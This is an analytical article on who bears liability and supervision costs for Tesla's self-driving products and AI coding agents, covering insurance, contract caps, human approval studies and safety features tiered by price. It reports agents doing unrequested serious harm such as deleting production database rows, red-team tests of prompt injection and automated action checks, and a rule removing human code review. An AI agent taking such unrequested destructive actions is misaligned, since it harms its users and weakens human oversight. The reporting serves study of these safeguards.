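State law does not fully settle who pays. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic enforcement. With a private Cybercab, that owner could be the person who owns the car or Tesla, which controls the software. Florida treats the driving system itself as the operator. Both rules determine who broke a traffic law, not who compensates a victim.

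An insurer that pays a victim could sue Tesla for a defect in the software. A successful suit would shift the cost to the company that can make the car safer, but suing only makes sense when the claim is large enough to justify the expense. If an insurer pays $15,000 for a minor crash and would need $100,000 of expert evidence to prove a software defect, it will absorb the loss and raise premiums. Tesla could then avoid most of the cost of frequent minor crashes while still facing lawsuits over deaths.

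Tesla also sells car insurance in some states, including Texas. If it insured Cybercabs there, it would pay for crashes out of the premiums and have a direct reason to prevent minor crashes too.

The subscription fee is a poor guide to Tesla's liability. According to TechSpot, Musk has called $299 a month "too high" and suggested $115. At that price, a Cybercab subscription would cost $16 a month more than the supervised system, rather than $200 more, but Tesla's liability for a crash would be the same.

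Tesla had not begun these sales by 3 December 2026. Musk said that day that Tesla would sell "a few" in December, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. Tesla still had to finish the software that lets an owner rescue a stuck car.

The federal safety regulator, NHTSA, hasn't decided whether Tesla properly certified the Cybercab. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can check them afterward. On 3 September it opened an audit covering about 1,000 Cybercabs. It is asking, among other things, how far Tesla relied on the idea that some safety standards don't apply to a car without a steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

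The regulator then ordered Tesla to answer under oath, with $139 million at stake (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). The deadline was 30 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers*). Tesla answered all 21 questions, but the public version of its response contains no information (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). The investigation was still open on 3 December, according to Levin. The audit could affect whether Tesla may sell the car, but it won't determine who pays after a crash.

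### British, European and American law

Britain has a clearer answer for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorize such a car, and a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. Prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat with speeding or running a red light while the car is driving itself, but that person still has to take over when the car signals them to. For journeys where nobody on board has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator takes on other duties, such as dealing with breakdowns.

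An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. The car's insurer pays anyone hurt while the car was driving itself, including the person in the driver's seat, and can then recover the money from a liable manufacturer. An injured owner can be paid without proving a software defect, whereas an American driver in McGee's position might get nothing.

The 2024 Act also makes it an offense to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself. A company therefore risks prosecution if it charges more by implying that a car is more autonomous than it is, while leaving responsibility with the driver. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet applied it to private cars.

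The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. An injured person doesn't have to show that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the company withholds relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect. The company can't use its contract to exclude this liability, and it remains liable for defects it introduces through later updates.

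Under the Directive, a company can't reduce what it owes a victim by showing that someone else was also at fault. In a case like *Benavides*, if a European court found the car defective, the victims could initially recover the full $129 million from Tesla instead of 33% of it. Tesla would then have to pursue the driver for his part. The Directive does not, however, provide for punitive damages.

The Directive protects people better against harm from cars than from office agents. It covers injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses or a breach of privacy alone. A person could claim for family photos that an agent deleted, but a company could not claim for the loss of its customer database.

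US senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers over defects. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish information about how it works.

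Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems. It stalled in committee in March 2026 but could return, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

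### What AI companies' contracts promise

With agents, the vendor's liability does rise with the price, because contracts often cap damages at the amount the customer has paid. These were the standard limits in 2025:

| Contract | Most the vendor would pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, individual plans | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
| OpenAI, business customers | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, individual plans | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
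| Anthropic, business customers | 12 months' fees |

Under OpenAI's formula, the liability limit after a year is $240 on a $20-a-month plan and $2,400 on a $200-a-month plan. If an agent did $50,000 of damage, the company would pay at most 0.5% of the loss on the cheaper plan and 4.8% on the more expensive one. The customer would bear almost all of the loss on either plan.

Usage-based pricing also raises the limit, but more slowly than the agent's working hours increase. In the earlier example, leaving an agent running overnight raised a developer's monthly bill from $45 to $645. The 12-month limit rises from $540 to $7,740, making it about 14 times as high, while the agent works 25 times as many hours. If harm rises in proportion to hours worked, the vendor's maximum share of it falls by more than 40%. Unreviewed work could well do more harm per hour, which would lower the share further.

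Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms made users responsible for actions Claude takes on their behalf. This matters for an agent that shops, because most US states let software make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the purchase. The user may then owe the shop for an unwanted order and have only a small claim against the AI company.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend business customers, but usually not individual subscribers, if someone claims that the AI infringed a copyright or other intellectual property right. This indemnity doesn't cover losses when an agent deletes a database or sends medical records to the wrong person. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but those contracts are rarely public.

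A cap on the vendor's liability doesn't stop outsiders from suing the vendor, but they will often sue the business that used the agent instead. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because the chatbot on its website had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An airline in that position could ask its AI vendor for the money, but the contract would limit what it could recover.

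Vendors that charge only for successful work give up the fee when a task fails, but they don't usually pay for any damage it causes.

### What insurers charge for autonomy

In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half as much for each mile driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on, starting in Arizona. Suppose the normal rate is 6 cents a mile, and an owner drives 700 of 1,000 monthly miles with the system on. The insurance bill falls from $60 to $39, and the $21 saving lowers the net cost of Tesla's $99 monthly software fee to $78.

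Lemonade loses money if it underestimates the risk, which makes its discount better evidence of safety than Tesla's advertising. But Lemonade may be accepting low profits to attract Tesla owners. The discount applies to a car with a driver watching, so it doesn't show how safely the software drives alone. It doesn't raise Tesla's liability either, because Lemonade still pays for its customers' crashes.

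Insurance for a private Cybercab will be harder to price than insurance for an ordinary car. With an ordinary car, an insurer can use the driver's age and record, but a Cybercab's owner has almost no effect on how it drives. All Cybercabs run Tesla's software, so one bad update could cause crashes that lead to claims on many policies at once.

Insurers have also begun to cover agents. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla started selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A US start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced in early 2026 that it had obtained such insurance. If an insurer charges less for agents with better safeguards, vendors have a reason to add safeguards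 even when their contracts exclude liability for harm.

Other insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any claim involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. These exclusions matter most to businesses that rely on their general liability policy and haven't noticed the change.

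Suppose a clinic pays $100,000 a year for an agent that runs without supervision. The agent publishes patients' records, and a court orders the clinic to pay them $2 million. The vendor's contract limits its contribution to $100,000, or 5% of the award, and the clinic's insurer pays nothing because the policy excludes harm caused by AI. The clinic must pay the other $1.9 million itself. If it has only $500,000, the patients don't receive the remaining $1.4 million.

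## Do people who buy autonomy supervise less?

Holding users responsible for a machine's mistakes prevents harm only if they watch it closely enough to step in. Critics of autonomy tiers expect that people who have paid to avoid watching a machine will stop watching it, even when it still needs supervision. Several studies show that people are less attentive to a machine as it does more of the work, but no study has isolated the effect of paying for autonomy. Whether reduced attention leads to harm depends on what replaces the user's supervision.

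### Drivers who let the car steer

Much of the evidence on drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which IIHS and MIT lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, combined lane centering with cruise control that kept a distance from the car ahead, and drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel. Cameras recorded when drivers handled a phone or the car's controls, ate, or groomed themselves.

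Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of highway driving time each group spent on these distractions. The figures come from *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, no automation | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, no automation | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
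|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B started out less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second half of the month they were more distracted. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on distractions from the start. With cruise control alone, the group spent 18% to 19%, close to its level without any automation, so most of the increase came when the car also steered.

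Group C had the newest software and drove more on highways. The group's training also stressed the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B heard more about its limits. The study can't show which of these factors caused the difference between the groups. If it was the training, a carmaker's advertising could have a similar effect.

The samples are also very small. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist. Once the researchers accounted for differences between individual drivers, group A was not significantly more distracted overall with Pilot Assist than without it in either half of the month.

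Drivers also learn how little attention a system requires. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a second study, in which 14 people new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured drivers' attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. In a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

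Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Camera footage showed that drivers were looking away and taking both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder, but they had learned to nudge the wheel in time to avoid an escalated warning. A carmaker that counted only escalated warnings might have wrongly concluded that its drivers were becoming more careful.

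A system's design can also keep drivers involved. Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others let the driver and the car steer together. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) reports a survey in which owners of systems that switch off were less willing than owners of the other kind to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations.

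### Tesla's rules on watching the road

Tesla now uses a camera to check where drivers are looking, and suspends Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for those who repeatedly ignore its warnings. It has also relaxed its definition of inattention, or talked about doing so, several times.

In early 2023 federal regulators looked into a plan to drop some reminders for experienced drivers. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that Musk had agreed with a Twitter user that drivers with more than 10,000 miles on the system shouldn't get alerts to keep their hands on the wheel. The Volvo study suggests that experience is a poor reason to relax monitoring, since two of its three groups became more distracted as they got used to the car. But it lasted only four weeks, so it can't show how people behave after 10,000 miles.

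In November 2025 Musk told shareholders that Tesla would look at its safety statistics and then let drivers text, probably within a month or two, according to TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows*. When a user asked on 4 December whether FSD version 14.2.1 already allowed texting, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025).

Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* (2025) found that the software gave no warnings for phone use in some traffic, but told the driver to look at the road in heavy congestion. EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025) points out that texting at the wheel was still illegal in 49 states and that the driver was still liable. Electrek argues that Tesla loosens its monitoring to make the system feel more capable than it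 is.

Seven weeks later, Musk said that letting drivers use a phone for the whole ride was one of the things that would make the software much more valuable. Tesla had already allowed subscribers a little phone use at no extra charge. It was also giving North American owners a free 30-day trial in December, so some of the drivers who could now look at their phones had paid nothing for the software. Since the price had not changed, any fall in attention that month would be due to the new rules or the new software.

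In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). A supervising driver is supposed to prevent such errors, so each report describes a case where the driver didn't do so in time. The reports can't show how often drivers succeed, because few people report an error they corrected.

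Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress urged the safety regulator, NHTSA, to act on drivers who misuse Tesla's systems, including by sleeping. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance. In one of these crashes, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Federal crash investigators later found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, so this was not simply a case of a driver leaving the car to drive itself.

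### Users who approve an agent's commands

In real use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of its plans. Nobody can tell from the 3% how many dangerous commands they miss, because the number of dangerous prompts is unknown. Anthropic avoided this problem in a study published in August 2026 by planting one dangerous command in each session.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode's automated action check. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

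| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. The programmer Simon Willison noted that auto mode would still not have prevented the other 11%. Together, the testers and the check would have caught only 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through.

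Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click through prompts quickly would also reach 50 sooner.

The study has several limits:

- Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts.
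- The testers weren't working on their own projects. Someone whose own database was at stake might read the prompts more carefully.
- The article doesn't say how many harmless commands the check blocked in this test. A check that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

Even so, the testers did so badly that real users could be several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

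Many users remove some approval prompts themselves. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

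However, experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They seem to stop checking each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something looks wrong. Counting approvals would therefore overstate how much less they supervised. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also cautions that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some of the change may just reflect people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

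### Code that nobody reads

A developer can let an agent run freely and still check the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this worked at a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

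The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. But the number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, so the percentages give only part of the picture. For every 100 pull requests before the change, the figures imply roughly the following:

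| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more code than before, but about nine times as many changes went through without any human review, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Reviewers were no less likely to look at a developer's AI-written changes than at the same developer's other changes in the same month, which suggests that the volume of work mattered more than trust in AI.

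Some companies have deliberately stopped having humans review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

### Does paying for it make people watch less?

Most people in these studies had not paid for the autonomy they were using. The Volvo drivers borrowed their cars, Anthropic's testers earned money for taking part, and the software company paid for its developers' AI tools. Their attention fell anyway, so people can supervise less without having paid for autonomy, though paying could still make the problem worse.

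The closest research concerns sunk costs, which a person has already paid and can't recover. These often seem to affect how much people use a product, though they shouldn't. Ho, Png and Reza (2018), in *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars*, found that people in Singapore who had paid more for their cars drove them more. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, randomly assigned buyers of theater season tickets to pay full price or get a discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season.

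If drivers behave the same way, someone who paid $8,000 for driving software would turn it on more often than someone who got it free. That could increase the total time they spend looking away, even if they were just as attentive whenever the system was on. For example, a driver who looks away for 20% of the distance driven with the system on would do so for 120 miles a month if they used it for 600 miles, and for 150 if wanting to get their money's worth raised that to 750. Neither study measured whether people who pay more become less careful during each mile.

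A high price might reduce attention more directly, because buyers may take it as a sign of quality or feel that they have paid not to have to watch the agent. Billing by the token could have the opposite effect, because a run that goes wrong wastes the customer's money for as long as it continues, so they have a reason to keep checking it. All of these effects are guesses.

Buyers and non-buyers differ before anyone pays, so comparing them can't show whether buying autonomy makes people supervise less. Suppose half of 1,000 drivers watch the road 90% of the time and the other half 70%, with or without a driving assistant. If 100 of the careful drivers and 300 of the others buy one, the buyers will watch the road 75% of the time on average and the non-buyers 83%. Comparing the two groups would make it look as though the purchase made people less careful, even though it changed nobody's behavior.

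In an IIHS survey of 600 regular users, 53% of those with GM's Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, according to Carrier Management. But the owners also differed in age and sex. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* notes that most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Most owners of both systems were men, while ProPILOT owners were split about evenly. Because of these differences, and because the systems have different names and rules, the survey can't show how paying for a system affected owners' beliefs. He et al. found a similar problem among developers, where early adopters of AI were producing far more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using it.

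An experiment can separate the two effects by offering a product at one price and then surprising some of the people who accept with a discount. Everyone who accepts has shown the same willingness to pay, so any later difference between those who got the discount and those who didn't comes from what they paid. *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2010) reports such an experiment with a water-purifying product in Zambia. Households that agreed to a higher price were more likely to use the product, but the amount they paid had no clear effect, so the sunk-cost findings may not carry over to every product. Nobody has published an experiment of this kind on how closely people supervise a car or an agent.

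### When less attention leads to more harm

Passengers in Waymo's driverless taxis don't supervise the driving, and the cars crash less often than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. It counts 64 crashes, excluding minor incidents that a person would not normally report to the police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

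Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample. Across all four cities, the cars had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to the 82% in Waymo's own later analysis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study and often drove empty, so fewer people were on board to get hurt.

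A Level 2 car has no such replacement for the driver. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. In police records from 17 states, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist hit the car in front 62% less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, but Rogues with only automatic braking and a collision warning hit it 49% less often than that same group. The extra reduction was as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for ProPILOT, as on fast ones.

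Jessica Cicchino, who led the analysis, then found that the difference was greatest in the dark. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights, which Nissan sold in a premium package. Some of the apparent benefit of automation therefore probably came from buying a more expensive car. The study also didn't find that partial automation caused more crashes. It covered cars from 2013 to 2019, whose systems did much less than today's.

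By contrast, features that step in only in an emergency have clear benefits. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that Mazdas with the fullest set of these features had 39% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding an alert for tired or distracted drivers brought no further improvement, perhaps because it rarely went off.

Better automation can make up for a less attentive driver, but only up to a point. Suppose a car needs the driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and the driver fails to do so 1% of the time. The car will crash once every 100,000 miles. If new software needs an intervention only once every 10,000 miles, the driver could fail 10% of the time without causing more crashes. If inattention pushes the failure rate above 10%, the car will crash more often than it did with the old software.

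With agents, an automated check replaces the user's approval, and it has done better in early data from real use. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another AI model graded the harm, and all the sessions came from users who had agreed to share their data.

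These sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes are serious, and the 6.3% figure will make human approval look worse than it is.

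The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic's article doesn't report what share of each kind was flagged. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often, perhaps because they run longer. If 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions were flagged, about 6 of the manual sessions and 7 of the auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, making auto mode slightly worse per session.

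The amount of work matters for the tester study too. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the check let through 116, so an agent in auto mode could attempt almost eight times as many before more got through than with the testers. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, though some of that is work it previously did in shorter pieces. In the earlier pricing example, an unattended six-hour run contained 24 times as much work as an attended half-hour session. If dangerous commands were equally common in both, about three times as many would get through in the six-hour run, although far fewer would get through per hour of work.

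He and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished code. As human review became rarer, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but the number of reversals per developer grew by about 40% because each developer shipped about 80% more changes. Reversals are a crude measure, since a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

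## Does the price include safety, or is safety sold separately?

An automated check can do a job that users do badly, but it costs money to build and run. If vendors cover that cost with what they charge for autonomy, higher prices could make products safer. But if they keep the best safeguards for their most expensive plans, customers who pay less may run the same agent with less protection. Company accounts show little about how vendors spend the income, while price lists show more clearly which customers get which protections.

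### Where the money goes

No carmaker or AI company appears to publish how much of its income from an autonomy tier it spends on safety. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense, but not the part spent on safety. Tesla reports one figure in its annual report, which also covers work on batteries, robots and manufacturing.

That total is a poor measure of safety spending. It rises when a company spends more on any research, including research that makes a product more autonomous before it is safe. Some work can't be divided into safety and capability, because a better driving model may be both more capable and less likely to crash. The total also leaves out safety work that companies book elsewhere, such as the computing that runs an automated check for customers, which would normally count as a cost of providing the service.

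A separate figure for safety would help but could still mislead. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on safety, launches an unsupervised tier and announces that $50 million of the tier's income will go to safety. If it also cuts its old safety budget to $70 million, total spending rises by only $20 million. Another reason for doubt is that, in Tsoy's model, a supplier spends more on safety only if customers will pay more for a safer product.

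Individual safety projects are easier to observe than safety budgets. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it ran a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that got past the automated check. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

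Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in outside material, such as web pages, could hijack the agent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex's automatic review mode. But even with no check, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

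Anthropic has not published what this testing cost or where the money came from. It had a commercial reason to pay for the testing, because it wanted customers to leave agents running for hours, and an early disaster could have put them off. This fits the view that income from selling autonomy supports safety, but investors' money could have paid for the same tests.

### Who pays for the automated check

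When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, it warned that the mode's safety check could slightly increase token use, cost and delay. That August, it stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the check's tokens and planned to do the same for Enterprise and API customers within about a month, but it is unclear whether it has.

A charge per check can lead customers to check too little. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions would do $20 of damage, and the check catches 89% of such actions, as Anthropic's did in its tester study. Checking 10,000 actions then prevents $17.80 of expected damage and, at a tenth of a cent per check, costs the customer $10.

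- If the customer would bear all of the damage, the checks save $17.80 for $10, and the customer buys them.
- If half of the damage would fall on outsiders, the checks save the customer only $8.90, and the customer turns them off.

The invented fee is tiny, but it leads the customer to drop a check that prevents more harm than it costs. A customer who underestimates the danger would make the same choice even if none of the harm fell on outsiders. Experience might not correct the mistake, because most checks find nothing. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one blocked action, so an engineer there could go through many sessions without seeing any benefit from the check.

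A charge could also push customers toward bypassPermissions mode. Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were already moving toward that setting.

A vendor that includes safety checks in a flat fee, instead of billing for each one, no longer earns more by running useless checks, but it can save money by using a weaker classifier or checking fewer actions. Anthropic has a reason not to weaken the checks too much, because subscribers who trust auto mode may run longer jobs and move to larger plans. The subscription price now includes this safeguard, but customers can't see how much Anthropic spends on it.

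### Which plans come with which protections

Other safeguards depend more on the plan. An audit log records what users and the system did, so a company can reconstruct an incident. Spending caps can stop a runaway agent from using up a budget, and administrator controls let a company restrict what its employees' agents may do. An isolated environment keeps an agent away from files and systems it doesn't need.

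| Protection | Individual plans | Team or business plans | Enterprise plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated action check | Claude Code and Codex | Claude Code and Codex | Claude Code and Codex |
| Audit logs | None from Claude | None from Claude | Claude |
| Spending limits | Claude: a usage allowance, plus any extra the user buys | Claude: caps for the organization and some users | Claude: caps set by administrators |
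| Administrator controls | No administrator | Claude: different permissions for different roles | Claude: also network controls and custom data retention |
| Isolated environment | Codex sandbox | Codex sandbox | Codex sandbox; Microsoft sells cloud PCs by the hour |

Anthropic gives Team customers role-based permissions and spending caps, and offers usage analytics for Claude Code on both Team and Enterprise. According to help pages quoted in *Claude Team vs Enterprise* (2026), only Enterprise customers get audit logs and the Compliance API, which lets a company feed data about its use of Claude into its own monitoring software. In May the price list showed role-based access as an Enterprise extra, so it seems to have moved to the cheaper Team plan since then.

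A small organization can still get the logs, because Anthropic sells Enterprise online as well as through its sales staff, but it would pay for all usage on top of the seat fee. The developer in the earlier example who ran one attended session every working day would cost $45 a month on Enterprise. That is $20 more than a standard Team seat, if the seat's allowance covered the same work. The difference would be much larger for a developer who ran long jobs every night.

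Audit logs can show which file an agent leaked and when, though they don't prevent the leak. A clinic with ten employees may need these logs as much as a hospital does, since its patients face the same harm. An individual developer may need them less, because the record of a single coding session is often enough to reconstruct what happened.

Isolation is less closely tied to price. OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox, and each dot gets its own cloud computer even on the $20 plan. Claude Code customers can set up an isolated environment themselves if they know how. Microsoft charges 40 cents an hour for Windows 365 for Agents, a cloud PC sold mainly as a place for agents to use desktop software. Running an agent there also keeps its work off an employee's computer.

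For the six-hour overnight run in the earlier example, the cloud PC would add $2.40, or 8%, to a $30 token bill. That is a modest charge for isolation, but it has the same drawback as a charge per check, because a customer can avoid it by running the agent on an ordinary work computer.

### Agent 365 and separate oversight

Microsoft sells agent oversight as a separate product, Agent 365. It lets a company see which agents it has, who is responsible for them and what they may access, and it also covers agents from other vendors. Microsoft launched it in May 2026, and Microsoft (2026) reports that customers had registered more than 50 million agents by 17 November.

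Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) still listed Agent 365 at $15 per user a month in August. Companies can also get it in Microsoft 365 E7, a $99 bundle that includes the Copilot assistant. To explain why Copilot customers need both products, Microsoft (2026) writes that "Agent 365 is about controlling what AI is allowed to do".

Microsoft includes some of these controls with any of its cloud subscriptions:

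| Included with a Microsoft cloud subscription | Requires an Agent 365 license |
|---|---|
| A list of agents, each with its own identity | Automatic management of agents over their lifetime |
| Blocking or deleting an agent | Limits on which tools an agent can use |
| Basic usage data | Advanced usage data |
| Blocking unapproved agents on employees' computers | Detecting and blocking threats to agents |
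| Finding AI software on employees' computers | Preventing agents from leaking sensitive data |

Audit logs appear on both of Microsoft's lists, which leaves it unclear what customers get for free.

An administrator without a license can therefore block a dangerous agent after noticing it, but many of the tools for noticing it or limiting it in advance cost extra. That changed slightly in November, when Microsoft extended some usage data, including agents' error rates and run times, to more Microsoft 365 plans, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026).

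Microsoft charges for Agent 365 by the person rather than by the agent, so a licensed employee can add a hundred agents at no extra charge for oversight. This avoids the main problem with a charge per check. But a company can still save money by licensing fewer people. Agent 365 costs $180,000 a year for 1,000 employees and $9,000 for 50. Microsoft says that if an unlicensed employee is responsible for an agent, the agent's activity "is not entitled to Agent 365 protections".

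Some customers can't buy the protection without first upgrading something else. Microsoft requires most office users to have Microsoft 365 E5, a more expensive plan than E3, or two of its security packages. It illustrates the rule with a company that has these users:

- 5,000 with E3 and Copilot
- 1,000 with E5
- 2,500 frontline workers with the necessary security packages

The company can buy Agent 365 for only 3,500 of these 8,500 people. The other 5,000 all have Copilot, so they may well be using agents. Microsoft gives a technical reason, which is that Agent 365 relies on security features in the more expensive plan, but Microsoft also decided which features each plan includes. Among current AI products, this is the clearest case of cheaper plans having weaker protection.

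### The log that caught an intrusion

Microsoft's decision to charge for security records had serious consequences in 2023. That May, hackers whom investigators linked to China began reading email accounts on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They got in by using a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials. They reached 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

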